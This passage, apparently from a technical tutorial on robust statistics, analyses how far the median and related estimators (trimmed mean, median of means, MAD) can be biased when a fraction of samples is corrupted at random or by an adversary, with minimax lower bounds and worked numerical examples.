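The proof uses the same counting argument in the other direction. In the example, the attack produces an error of at least 0.15 with 95 per cent probability. As n grows, this lower bound and the upper bound of 0.37 both approach 0.25, so no proof could show that the median has a smaller bias against this adversary. The lemma applies only to the median and does not rule out a better estimator.

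### Why removing samples matters and seeing them does not

Kamath lists two advantages that the replacement adversary has over random contamination: it sees the samples before acting, and it can remove points as well as add them. For the median, the doubling comes from removing points.

The prescient adversary, who reads all the data but cannot choose which samples to corrupt, causes the same bias as random contamination. The best way to push the median up is to replace the corrupted samples with very high values, whatever the other samples are. Seeing the data helps only because the adversary can tell which way chance has already moved the median and push it further in that direction. In the example with 1,000 samples, the gain from doing so is about 0.02 under the normal approximation, and this gain vanishes as n grows.

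Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, studied an adversary who inspects the true samples and then adds points without removing any. They found that the median's error is at most √(π/2)ε, plus smaller terms. Since √(π/2) is 1.25, this is the same bias as under random contamination. (They call this model "strong contamination", a name that most authors keep for the replacement adversary.)

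Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, match the replacement adversary with one who must choose a distorted distribution before any samples are drawn. The distorted distribution may differ from the true one by at most ε in the probability of any event, and the statistician receives independent samples from it. This adversary never sees a sample but can still move a probability of ε from below the centre to far above it. The median of the distorted distribution is then the (1/2 + ε)-quantile of the true one, so the bias is again about 2.51ε.

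Blanc and Valiant prove that the two adversaries are equivalent for every statistical task, up to a polynomial increase in the sample size. An algorithm that works against the blind adversary also works against one who sees the samples if it collects a larger dataset and runs on a random subset of it. Some tasks do need the extra data. One of their examples is estimating the size of an unknown subset of m numbers from uniform draws from that subset. When the adversary can only delete samples, about √m draws are enough against a blind one, but about m are needed against one who sees the draws. With few draws, the size can be estimated from the repeats, and an adversary who sees the draws can delete those repeats. The median needs neither a larger dataset nor a random subset, because the counting bound holds for the full dataset.

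A similar factor of two appears in learning theory, where an algorithm learns a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, recall that the best error of a deterministic rule is ε/(1 − ε) when chance selects the corrupted examples and 2ε when the adversary does. These errors are exactly twice the corresponding shifts in the median's level, ε/(2(1 − ε)) and ε. The terminology also differs here. Learning theorists say "malicious" when chance selects the examples and "nasty" when the adversary does, while Altschuler and colleagues use "malicious" when the adversary selects them.

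The gap can be much larger for algorithms that have to run in polynomial time. Blanc and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), then for every ratio r there are rules that can be learned efficiently when a share η of the examples is corrupted at random, but not when an adversary chooses a share η/r to corrupt. This result assumes that the examples follow a known distribution. When the algorithm has to work for every distribution, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent.

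### A fixed or a random number of replacements

If the adversary replaces exactly εn samples, the proof is simpler. The median can reach μ + λ only if at least (1/2 − ε)n of the clean samples were at least that high. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the clean samples alone gives the same bound as before, Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε + t), however the adversary chooses which ones to replace.

When the number of replacements is random, the proof by a single count requires that what happens to each sample depend only on that sample's own value, as in the income survey. An adversary who reads the whole dataset and then replaces a binomial number of samples violates this condition. The n coin flips that set the number of replacements and the n clean samples are still independent, so Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to all 2n terms. This gives t = √(log(2/δ)/n), which is larger by a factor of √2, and the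 bound in the example becomes 0.41. The two-stage proof of Altschuler and colleagues also covers this adversary and gives a bound of 0.50.

Diakonikolas and colleagues regard the difference between a fixed and a random number of corrupted samples as negligible, and for large datasets it is. Among a million samples with ε = 0.1, the number of corrupted samples exceeds its expected value by more than 0.5 per cent only about one time in twenty. Among 1,000 samples, the excess is more than 15 per cent equally often, which is enough to affect the second digit of the error.

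### Samples with different corruption rates

Often the statistician knows which samples are more trustworthy. Let εᵢ be the known probability that sample i is false, independently of its true value. The bound for the plain median depends only on the average of the εᵢ, which can waste what the statistician knows about individual samples.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 readings from a good instrument, each corrupted with probability 0.01, and 1,000 from a poor one, each corrupted with probability 0.39. The average corruption rate is 0.2, and at 95 per cent confidence the bound on the median's error is 0.42 for all 2,000 readings. Discarding the poor instrument's readings lowers the bound to 0.12. If corruption may also depend on the true values, the bounds rise to 0.61 and 0.13 respectively.

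A gentler option is a weighted median, the point with half of the total weight on each side. For weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the counting proof gives a bound of

Φ⁻¹((1/2 + t)/(1 − ε_w)), with ε_w = Σwᵢεᵢ and t = √(log(2/δ) Σwᵢ²/2).

Moving weight to the cleaner samples reduces ε_w, but concentrating it on fewer samples increases t. In the example, the best weight for the poor instrument is zero, but it would become positive if that instrument's rate fell below about 9 per cent.

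Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, determined how much any such method can achieve. Let N(r) be the number of samples whose corruption rate is at most r. For Gaussian samples with variance 1, the smallest squared error that an estimator can guarantee with probability 4/5 is, up to constant factors,

min over r of (1/N(r) + r²),

provided that this minimum is below a small constant. The estimator that achieves it is the ordinary median of the samples with rates up to the best r. In practice, one can sort the samples by their rates and keep adding them until the next rate exceeds about one over the square root of the number already kept. Beyond that cutoff, extra samples can improve the error by at most a constant factor, however many there are.

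For the lower bound, suppose the true mean is either h or −h. If a sample's corruption rate is high enough, the adversary can give it the same distribution in both cases, with a density proportional to the larger of the two Gaussian densities at each point. The area under this pointwise maximum is 2Φ(h), so the rate must be at least 1 − 1/(2Φ(h)), which is about 0.8h for small h. Such samples are useless for telling the two means apart. The statistician must use the samples with lower rates, and needs on the order of 1/h² of them even if none are corrupted. With fewer, every estimator makes an error of order h in at least one of the two cases. The largest h for which this happens matches the formula.

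The adversary in this result cannot choose which samples to corrupt. In one dimension this restriction hardly matters, because without it the modified count still bounds the error of the same estimator by Φ⁻¹(1/2 + r + t), which has the same order as before. Here t is computed from the N(r) samples kept.

The theorem describes how the error scales but is not useful for computing margins. Its proof covers any number of dimensions and multiplies the formula by a constant of 432,450. The theorem also requires the minimum to be below 1/432,450, so it applies only when there are more than 432,450 almost perfectly clean samples. For the two instruments, the weighted count is the practical choice.

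Chaudhuri and colleagues also ran simulations with 10,000 samples, drawing the corruption rates at random and the false values from a Gaussian centred at 100. Discarding and reweighting both beat the plain median, but it was unclear whether reweighting had any advantage over discarding. Estimates of the corruption rates that are correct to within a constant factor, perhaps based on each source's past performance, give the same scaling as exact rates. In d dimensions, it is still unknown whether the unreliable samples can help, and the upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d.

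## The error no estimator can avoid

If a tenth of the samples are corrupted at random, the median can be off by 0.14 standard deviations, however many samples there are. No other estimator can guarantee a smaller error, because two different true means can lead to exactly the same corrupted data, and every estimator is then off by at least 0.14 standard deviations for one of them.

### One density for two means

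As before, let σ = 1 and let b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), the median's bias under random contamination. Take two Gaussians with means −b and b. Their densities, φ(x + b) and φ(x − b), cross at 0, with the first higher on the left and the second higher on the right. Following the higher curve everywhere and scaling it down by 1 − ε gives

g(x) = (1 − ε) max{φ(x + b), φ(x − b)}.

The area under the higher curve is Φ(b) on each side of 0. The total area under g is therefore 2(1 − ε)Φ(b), which equals 1 by the definition of b, so g is a probability density.

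An adversary can produce g from either Gaussian. If the true mean is −b, the clean samples contribute (1 − ε)φ(x + b). To the left of 0 this already equals g. To the right, the adversary has to add (1 − ε)(φ(x − b) − φ(x + b)), which is positive. The added mass is

(1 − ε)(Φ(b) − Φ(−b)) = (1 − ε)(2Φ(b) − 1) = 1 − (1 − ε) = ε,

exactly the share that the adversary controls. If the true mean is b, the adversary adds the mirror image on the left.

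An estimate less than b away from −b must be negative, and one less than b away from b must be positive. The data have the same distribution whether the true mean is −b or b, so the probabilities of being that close in the two cases add up to at most 1. The estimator therefore errs by b or more with probability at least one half in at least one case. This holds at every sample size, even for a statistician who knows ε, σ and the formula for g. The median of g is 0, which is b away from both means, so in the limit of large n the sample median achieves the smallest possible worst-case error.

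With ε = 0.1, the two means are −0.14 and 0.14. When the true mean is the lower one, the false values all lie above 0 and are densest about one standard deviation above it. About 99 per cent of them are below 3, so discarding outliers would remove very few. In a very large sample, a test could detect that g is not quite Gaussian, but the statistician still would not know on which side the false values lie.

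Means less than 2b apart are also indistinguishable, because a smaller corruption fraction is enough to hide the difference. Means more than 2b apart can always be distinguished, because contamination moves the median by at most b, and a corrupted distribution that could have come from either Gaussian would need a median within b of both means. Agrawal and colleagues prove both results and use the 2b threshold in their lower bound on the losses of bandit algorithms.

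### Which distributions favour the median

*Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) presents Huber's 1964 proof in a few lines. The proof keeps the true mean at 0 and shifts the contaminated density g by b, once to the right and once to the left. Both shifted densities are valid contaminations of the standard Gaussian. If shifting the data shifts the estimate by the same amount, the two estimates are 2b apart, so at least one is b or more from 0. The argument with two means gives the same bound without this assumption.

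Loh notes that the construction needs only a symmetric density with a single peak. Each of the two shifted copies is then higher on its own side of the midpoint, so the adversary never has to add negative probability. Agrawal and colleagues quote the general result from the textbook *Robust Statistics* by Peter Huber and Elvezio Ronchetti. For any single-peaked distribution that is symmetric about 0, with distribution function F, the median has the smallest worst-case bias of all estimators that shift with the data, and that bias is F⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))). The result applies even to the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

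*A note on bias robustness of the median* (Chen, 1998) proves that the median can lose this advantage when the distribution is not symmetric. Suppose the samples come from an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, shifted by an unknown amount, and ε = 0.1. Random contamination can move the median by up to 0.118 but the 0.4-quantile by only up to 0.105. Since the distance between these two quantiles is known, a statistician can estimate the shift from the 0.4-quantile with a smaller worst-case bias.

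### An adversary who can also delete

The corresponding argument for the replacement adversary uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If two distributions are at distance ε, we can draw a pair of samples, one from each, that are equal with probability 1 − ε. The University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) proves this and uses it to describe corruption. An adversary who sees the true sample can replace it with the other member of the pair, and needs to change it only with probability ε.

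Take Gaussians with means −h and h, and let the adversary aim for an even mixture of the two. The mixture's distance from each Gaussian is half the distance between them, which is 2Φ(h) − 1. The adversary therefore succeeds if 2Φ(h) − 1 = 2ε, or

h = Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε).

This equals the median's bias against this adversary, which is 0.25 at ε = 0.1, so again no estimator has a smaller worst-case error. If the true mean is −h, the adversary replaces a sample at distance x below 0 with probability (1 − e^(−2hx))/2 and puts the false value above 0. At ε = 0.1, it replaces a true sample one standard deviation below 0 about one time in five.

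The lecture compares two Gaussians without the mixture. Samples from one could be clean, or they could be corrupted samples from the other. This argument is simpler, but the Gaussians can be only ε apart in total variation distance, instead of 2ε. For small ε, it therefore gives a lower bound of 1.25ε, half the true value. In large datasets, an adversary who can corrupt a fixed number of samples, slightly more than εn, can almost always carry out the same attack.

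Random contamination of a fraction ε of the samples can hide the difference between two distributions if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), the condition that Chen and colleagues use for their general lower bound. The replacement adversary can hide a distance of 2ε. Setting the two limits equal shows that replacing a chosen fraction ε corresponds to contaminating a random fraction 2ε/(1 + 2ε), as derived earlier for the median. This correspondence therefore also applies to the best possible estimator.

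Ando and Kimura (2002), in *A characterization of the neighborhoods defined by certain special capacities*, prove that the median is optimal against a family of adversaries who remove part of the true distribution and add false values. For symmetric, unimodal distributions, their formula gives both F⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) and F⁻¹(1/2 + ε) as special cases.

### The minimax rate

The minimax error is the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee in the worst case. It is at least of order ε because of the indistinguishable pairs, and at least of order 1/√n even when the data are clean.

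The average of n clean Gaussian samples contains all their information about μ and has standard deviation 1/√n. If the true mean is either −1/√n or 1/√n, the two possible distributions of this average overlap heavily, so every estimator errs by at least 1/√n with probability at least Φ(−1), about 16 per cent, in at least one of the two cases. For a smaller failure probability δ, the same argument gives an error of about √(2 log(1/δ)/n).

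The two arguments together give a lower bound on the minimax error of a constant times ε + 1/√n. The upper bounds for the median have the same form, so ε + 1/√n is the minimax rate when ε is bounded away from one half. The median's bias is optimal down to the constant, but its sampling error is not, because the mean is more accurate on clean data. An estimator closer to the mean can therefore be more accurate when there are few samples and little corruption.

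The choice of median matters more in several dimensions. For p coordinates with unit variance, Chen and colleagues prove that the minimax squared error is of order p/n or ε², whichever is larger, and that Tukey's median achieves it. Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives a squared error of order p/n or pε², whichever is larger. Its bias can therefore be of order √p ε, which for 100 coordinates is about ten times the order-ε bias of Tukey's median.

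### False samples with ordinary noise

All these lower bounds assume that the adversary controls the false values completely. Often it has less freedom. If an assistant sometimes puts the wrong object on a scale, the reading has the wrong mean, but the scale still adds its usual random error. Under mean-shift contamination, a false sample is z plus Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as in the true samples. The adversary can choose any z, but it has to do so without knowing the noise. (If it knew the noise, it could subtract it and produce any reading it liked.)

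*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) studies this model because of its use in genetics. A study may compute a test score for each of thousands of genetic variants. The scores of variants with no effect share a mean, which correlations between the scores can move away from zero. The scores of the other variants have means shifted from this shared one. These are the "corrupted" samples, and they are the ones researchers want to find, but recognizing them requires knowing the shared mean.

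An adversary restricted to shifts cannot produce the density g, because it would need false values that all lie on one side of 0, and a value with Gaussian noise can land anywhere. Against this adversary, a statistician with unlimited data can recover the true mean exactly for any ε below one half.

To see why, write each sample as X = M + Z, where Z is the noise and M is the value without noise. M equals μ with probability 1 − ε and the adversary's z otherwise. For any frequency ω, the average of the complex number e^(iωX) is then

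E[e^(iωX)] = E[e^(iωM)] e^(−ω²/2).

We can estimate the left-hand side from the data, and we know the last factor because the noise is Gaussian. Dividing the estimate by this factor removes the noise, a step called deconvolution. The averages of e^(iωM) at all frequencies ω determine the distribution of M, and μ is the only point where this distribution has more than half its mass.

Kotekal and Gao turn this into a test of a candidate mean m. After removing the noise, they multiply the average by e^(−iωm). If m is correct, the result is (1 − ε) + εζ, where ζ is a complex number of size at most 1, so at every frequency ω it lies in the disc of radius ε around 1 − ε. If m is wrong by a distance a, then at ω = π/a the true samples contribute −(1 − ε) instead of 1 − ε, and the result lies outside the disc by at least 2(1 − 2ε), whatever shifts the adversary chose.

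With finite data, the estimator searches near the sample median for the candidate that fits best over a limited range of frequencies. The range must be limited because dividing by e^(−ω²/2) also magnifies the sampling error.

### What exact recovery costs

The sampling error in the average of e^(iωX) is about 1/√n, and removing the noise multiplies it by e^(ω²/2). To detect an error of a in the candidate mean, the statistician needs frequencies of order 1/a, and therefore a sample size exponential in 1/a². *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the required sample size as 2^Θ(1/a²) for a fixed ε, where Θ means that the exponent is correct up to a constant factor. Considering this exponential alone, if accuracy a required 100 samples, accuracy a/2 would require 100⁴, or 100 million.

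Any estimator needs exponentially many samples to tell the means −a and a apart. To make them look alike, the adversary has to cancel a difference of 2(1 − ε) sin(ωa) at each frequency ω, and its shifts can contribute at most 2ε. Kotekal and Gao construct shifts that do this up to a frequency of about ε/a. At higher frequencies, the Gaussian noise suppresses most of the difference. The number of samples needed is therefore exponential in (ε/a)², so a given accuracy takes far fewer samples when there is less corruption.

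By a rough calculation, if the adversary cancels as much of the difference as it can at a single frequency ω, at least (2(1 − ε) sin(ωa) − 2ε)e^(−ω²/2) remains. With ε = 0.1 and a = 0.07, half the median's bias, this lower bound peaks at 0.007. The sampling error 1/√n falls to that level at about 20,000 samples. With a = 0.035, the peak is 0.000044, and reaching it takes about 500 million samples.

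Kotekal and Gao give the minimax error as a function of the sample size. When the number of shifted samples is between √n and n/4, the error is of order ε/√log(eε²n). With ε = 0.1, going from 1,000 samples to a million reduces this expression by a factor of only 1.8. Shifted means differ most from arbitrary false values near ε = 1/2. The unavoidable bias under random contamination by arbitrary values grows without limit there, while the error with shifted means still tends to zero, provided the clean samples outnumber the shifted ones by much more than √n. For a point estimate, the statistician does not need to know σ or ε in advance.

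The statistician does have to know the shape of the noise, which determines how many samples are needed. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to other distributions in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*. For Laplace noise, about ε²/a⁴ samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, because its high frequencies fade much more slowly than those of Gaussian noise. For some other distributions, the factor the statistician would divide by is exactly zero above a certain frequency. For example, when the noise has a density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², recovery beyond a certain accuracy is impossible even with unlimited data.

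Restricting the adversary to shifted means does not reduce the plain median's worst-case error. If the adversary shifts all the false samples far to the right, nearly all of them land above the median, and the median's error is b, the same as when the false values are arbitrary. At ε = 0.1, a shift of only three standard deviations produces a bias of 0.139, and the maximum is 0.140. This matters little with 1,000 samples, since by the rough calculation even halving the bias would take about 20,000. With millions of samples, a statistician who trusts the noise model can do better by deconvolution.

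## Sub-Gaussian data that are not Gaussian

The counting proof uses the Gaussian distribution only for the probability 1 − Φ(λ) that a true sample is at least μ + λ. If the true samples come from another distribution, we can replace Φ with its distribution function F and measure distances from its median m. The rest of the proof stays the same.

The result now limits the distance between the sample median and m, so it bounds the error in estimating the mean only if the mean equals m. The distribution must also have enough probability close to m, because otherwise neighbouring quantiles can be far apart. The tails hardly matter when ε is small. For example, with 1,000 samples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound under random contamination depends only on the quantiles between levels 0.397 and 0.603.

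The Cauchy distribution meets both requirements even though it has no mean. The average of 1,000 Cauchy samples is as widely spread as a single sample, but their median is a good estimate of the centre. With scale 1, the distribution function is F(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, and the 0.603-quantile is 0.34 above the centre. So if a tenth of 1,000 such samples are corrupted, their median is still within 0.34 of the centre with probability at least 95 per cent.

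Comparing this bound with the Gaussian one requires a measure of spread that exists for both distributions, such as the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between a sample and the median. The MAD is 1 for this Cauchy distribution and 0.67σ for a Gaussian. In units of the MAD, the bound is 0.34 for Cauchy samples and 0.39 for Gaussian ones, so the heavy-tailed data have the smaller error bound.

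### Two light-tailed distributions that fail

A coin that gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise is sub-Gaussian, with mean 0.4 and median 0. After 1,000 clean tosses the sample median is almost certain to be 0, which misses the mean by 0.4, or 0.82 standard deviations, and more tosses do not reduce this error. The median is still very stable, because in large samples it stays at 0 until random contamination reaches one sixth, and then it jumps to 1. If every recorded value has to be 0 or 1, the sample mean does much better, since 10 per cent random contamination raises it to at most 0.46.

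Symmetry alone does not keep the sample median close to the mean either. Suppose each sample is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The mean is 0, and every number from −1 to 1 is a median of the distribution. But the median of an odd number of samples is always −1 or 1, one standard deviation from the mean. With enough samples, a tiny amount of corruption can determine which. If 1 per cent random contamination adds only 1s, the probability that a sample is 1 rises to 50.5 per cent, and the median of about 27,000 samples is 1 with probability 95 per cent.

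Breaking the tie does not help much. If 2 per cent of the probability moves to 0, the median of a large clean sample is 0, which is correct. But random contamination of slightly less than 2 per cent is still enough to move the median to 1.

### A condition on the quantiles near the median

Altschuler and colleagues state the requirement in a general form. They choose a limit t̄ below one half and a non-decreasing function R, and assume that for every t up to t̄, the quantiles at levels 1/2 − t and 1/2 + t are within R(t) of the median m. Under this condition, the direct count gives

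|sample median − m| ≤ R((ε/2 + t)/(1 − ε))

with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nt²) under random contamination, as long as the argument of R is at most t̄. If corruption may depend on the true values, the right-hand side becomes R(ε + t). A bound on the error in the mean must also include the distance between m and μ, which is at most one standard deviation for any distribution with finite variance.

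For a Gaussian, R(t) is σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + t), which recovers the earlier bounds. For the coin, R(t) is 0 until t reaches 0.1 and 1 from there on. For the symmetric two-point distribution, with 0 taken as its median, R(t) is 1 for every positive t.

To get an error proportional to ε, Altschuler and colleagues add the assumption that F rises at least linearly near the median. Between any two points x and y in the central range, it must rise by at least |x − y|/(B · MAD), where B is a constant. Then R(t) = B · MAD · t, and the bound under random contamination is

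B · MAD · (ε/2 + t)/(1 − ε).

The distribution doesn't need a density, and B depends only on its shape, not on its location or scale. If the central range runs from the 0.25-quantile to the 0.75-quantile, B can be 4 for a uniform distribution, 4.7 for a Gaussian and 6.3 for a Cauchy distribution. (The paper's formula for the Gaussian has Φ⁻¹(3/4) in the numerator where its definition requires it in the denominator, which makes B too small by a factor of 2.2.)

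### When the tails matter again

In a symmetric distribution with a density, the 0.75-quantile is one MAD above the centre. Random contamination can move the median that far when 1/(2(1 − ε)) = 3/4, or ε = 1/3. The replacement adversary can do so at ε = 1/4. Below these fractions, the bias is at most one MAD, however heavy the tails are, but above them its size depends on the tails. The table gives the bias under random contamination in units of the MAD.

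| ε | Uniform | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.49 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 16 |
| 0.499 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 160 |

When ε is close to one half, each tenfold reduction in the remaining distance multiplies the Cauchy bias by about ten but adds little more than one MAD to the Gaussian bias. The condition on R reflects this, since t̄ must be at least ε/(2(1 − ε)), which approaches one half as ε does. With few samples, the tails also matter at smaller corruption fractions, because the sampling term t pushes the relevant quantiles further out.

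### Estimating the mean when only the tails are known

If we know only that the distribution is sub-Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1, the best possible error in estimating the mean is of order ε√log(1/ε) instead of ε. The extra factor arises because a few distant samples may be either corrupted or a real part of the distribution.

Suppose 99 per cent of the observed samples come from a standard Gaussian and the other 1 per cent all equal 3.03. These could be Gaussian samples with 1 per cent random contamination, in which case the true mean is 0, or clean samples from a distribution that takes the value 3.03 with probability 0.01, in which case the true mean is 0.03. The observed samples have the same distribution in both cases, so more data cannot distinguish them. Every estimator is therefore off by at least 0.015 in one of the two cases, with probability at least one half.

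The lump can't be much further out, because a sub-Gaussian distribution with s = 1 can have a lump of probability ε only up to a distance of about h = √(2 log(1/ε)), which is 3.03 at ε = 0.01. The two possible means differ by εh, so the unavoidable error is at least εh/2, or ε√(log(1/ε)/2). Someone who knows that the true samples are Gaussian can rule out the lump and avoid the extra factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain the same effect by what an adversary can do. A sample has to be about √log(1/ε) standard deviations from most of the others before we can be fairly confident that it is an outlier, so an adversary can place false values slightly closer than that without having them removed.

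In *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) use an adversary who lowers every sample above a high quantile to that quantile, so the result looks like clean data from a distribution with a shorter tail. This shifts the mean by only about ε/√log(1/ε) for Gaussian data, but by order ε√log(1/ε) for some sub-Gaussian distributions. Because this attack alters true samples according to their values, Lugosi and Mendelson suggest that the error under random contamination might be only of order ε. The example with the lump rules this out, since it uses only random contamination.

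They also prove that a version of the trimmed mean achieves the order ε√log(1/ε). A classical trimmed mean discards a share of the samples at each end and averages the rest. Their version has two steps:

1. Use one half of the data to find a low and a high quantile.
2. Clip each sample in the other half to the range between these two values, and average the results.

With sub-Gaussian data, both thresholds are within about √log(1/ε) standard deviations of the mean. Each corrupted sample can change the average by at most the distance between the thresholds divided by the number of samples averaged, so together they shift it by at most order ε√log(1/ε). Clipping the tails of the true distribution adds an error of at most the same order. The statistician needs to know only an upper bound on ε. However, the theorem's constants are very conservative, since it clips more than a fraction 8ε of the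 samples at each end, which is possible only for ε below 1/16.

The error of the trimmed mean on Gaussian data depends on how much is trimmed, so published results differ. Diakonikolas and colleagues list the trimmed mean among the estimators with an error of order ε, while *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* gives the order ε√log(1/ε). Thresholds at the 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles give the smaller error, because no corrupted value can then count as more than about 0.67σ from the centre, and clipping a symmetric distribution causes no bias. With skewed data, the same thresholds would cause a bias that remains even when ε is zero. Thresholds that move outwards as ε shrinks avoid this bias, but the error then includes the extra factor √log(1/ε).

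Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy stress that the factor √log(1/ε) is necessary for sub-Gaussian data. It is also small, at 1.5 for ε = 0.1, 2.1 for ε = 0.01 and 3.7 for ε = 10⁻⁶. In several dimensions, the polynomial-time algorithm in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (Dalalyan and Minasyan, 2020) achieves an error of the same order in ε.

If we know only that the variance is finite, the lump can be much further away. The University of Washington lecture compares a distribution that always gives 0 with one that gives 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The second has mean √ε and variance 1 − ε, and random contamination can turn the first into the second. At ε = 0.01, 1/√ε is 10 and the means differ by 0.1, so any estimator must have an error of at least 0.05 on one of the two. That is about four times the Gaussian bias of 0.013. Trimmed means achieve an error of order √ε.

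In each case, the error is on the order of ε times the greatest distance at which a fraction ε of the true samples could lie. The table omits constants and gives distances in units of the distribution's scale.

| What is known about the true distribution | Distance of a share ε | Best error | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite moment of order 1.5 | ε^(−2/3) | ε^(1/3) | 0.22 |
| Finite variance | ε^(−1/2) | ε^(1/2) | 0.10 |
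| Sub-Gaussian tails | √log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
| Symmetric, with enough mass near the centre | irrelevant | ε | 0.01 |

### Taking the median of batch means

Machine learning often uses a different fix, the median of means. It divides the n samples at random into k batches of m samples, averages each batch and takes the median of the k averages. By the central limit theorem, the average of a large batch is nearly Gaussian around μ, even if individual samples are not. For batches of 100 tosses of the coin with success probability 0.4, the median of the batch mean is 0.40. For the symmetric two-point distribution, the batch means have a standard deviation of 0.1 and many fall near 0, so a small corruption no longer moves their median far. Researchers have used this estimator to make regression, classification and clustering more robust.

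However, one false sample can spoil a whole batch. A replacement adversary with εn false samples can spoil up to εn of the n/m batches, a share of εm. *On the Optimality* therefore applies the earlier bound for chosen samples to the distribution of a batch mean, replacing n with k and ε with εm. Random contamination spoils a batch with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m. At ε = 0.01, this probability is about 10 per cent for batches of 10 and passes one half when batches reach 69 samples, where the guarantee no longer holds.

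Larger batches also have more accurate means, with a standard deviation of σ/√m, which offsets part of the damage. For nearly Gaussian batch means, the bias is about 2.5εm · σ/√m = 2.5ε√m σ, so it still grows with the batch size. Batching therefore doesn't help with Gaussian data, and the plain median (m = 1) has the smallest bias.

Small batches have the opposite problem, because their means keep some of the skewness of single samples. Minsker (2018), in *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators*, describes batching as a way to create data that are nearly symmetric around the mean. If the third moment is finite, the distribution function of the mean of m samples differs from a Gaussian one by at most a constant times E|X − μ|³/(σ³√m). An error of order 1/√m in the distribution function moves the median by order σ/m, because the batch mean has standard deviation σ/√m. More precisely, the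 median of a batch mean is about γσ/(6m) below μ, where γ is the skewness of X.

An exponential distribution with standard deviation 1 has a skewness of 2. Suppose that ε = 0.001 and that an adversary who knows the batches uses each false sample to corrupt a different batch and push the median down. In large samples, the errors are approximately as follows.

| Samples per batch | Spoiled batches | Error from corruption | Error from skewness | Total |
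|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.307 | 0.309 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| 41 | 4.1% | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 20% | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| 400 | 40% | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.065 |

The best batch size m balances an error that grows like ε√m against one that shrinks like 1/m, so m is proportional to ε^(−2/3) and the total error is proportional to ε^(2/3). *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator* proves this rate for distributions whose tails fall at least as fast as an exponential's, and that no batch size gives a better rate for some of them. Its simulations suggest that the same limit applies to sub-Gaussian distributions. For skewed data with light tails, the trimmed mean has a better rate, ε√log(1/ε). At ε = 0.001, this is 0.0026, while ε^(2/3) is 0.01.

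The error rate improves when the data are less skewed. If the first three standardized moments match those of a Gaussian, the rate is ε^(3/4), and matching more moments brings it closer to ε. For symmetric distributions with enough mass near the centre, a fixed batch size gives an error of order ε.

If the variance is finite and nothing else is known about the distribution, the paper uses about 2.5εn batches when n is large, so that at most 40 per cent of them can be spoiled. The error then has the optimal order √ε, but it has that order even for well-behaved data. At ε = 0.01 each batch has 40 samples, and an adversary who knows the batches can move the estimate by 0.20σ for Gaussian data, compared with 0.025σ for the plain median. The right batch size depends on what the statistician is willing to assume about the distribution. In distributed training, each machine averages its own data,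 so the batch size is the number of samples per machine, which is fixed in advance.

### When the variance is unknown

The Gaussian error bounds are multiples of σ, so we need to estimate σ to turn them into an interval. The sample standard deviation is as vulnerable to a single bad value as the mean, but the median absolute deviation (MAD) is robust. For a Gaussian, half of the samples lie within Φ⁻¹(3/4)σ = 0.674σ of the mean, so dividing the MAD by 0.674 estimates σ.

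The ten laboratory readings from the beginning have a standard deviation of 0.18 and a MAD of 0.1, which gives an estimate of 0.15 for the standard deviation. When a typing error turns the 4.8 into 1,000, the standard deviation rises to 315, but the estimate from the MAD rises only to 0.22.

Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the median and the scaled MAD together are enough to estimate the whole Gaussian. With at least a constant times log(1/δ)/ε² samples, the fitted distribution is within a constant times ε of the true one in total variation distance. This is the best possible order, so not knowing σ affects only the constant.

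The constant still matters for an interval, because an underestimate of σ makes it too short. At ε = 0.1, false values placed exactly at μ lower the scaled MAD to 0.87σ in large samples, while enormous ones raise it to 1.14σ. To be safe, we can ask how small the MAD could be. Half of all samples lie within one MAD of the median. Even if every false sample is among them, a share (1/2 − ε)/(1 − ε) of the true samples must be there as well. A range of half-width r contains at most 2Φ(r/σ) − 1 of a Gaussian, wherever its centre is. In large samples, therefore,

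σ ≤ MAD / Φ⁻¹((3 − 4ε)/(4(1 − ε))).

The divisor is the usual 0.674 at ε = 0 and 0.59 at ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.1, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the earlier margin of 0.26σ becomes 0.44 times the MAD. Ignoring the MAD's sampling error, this is between 0.26σ and 0.34σ, depending on the false values. For clean Gaussian data, that sampling error has a standard deviation of about 4 per cent at this sample size, so a rigorous interval must be slightly wider and reserve part of δ for the error.

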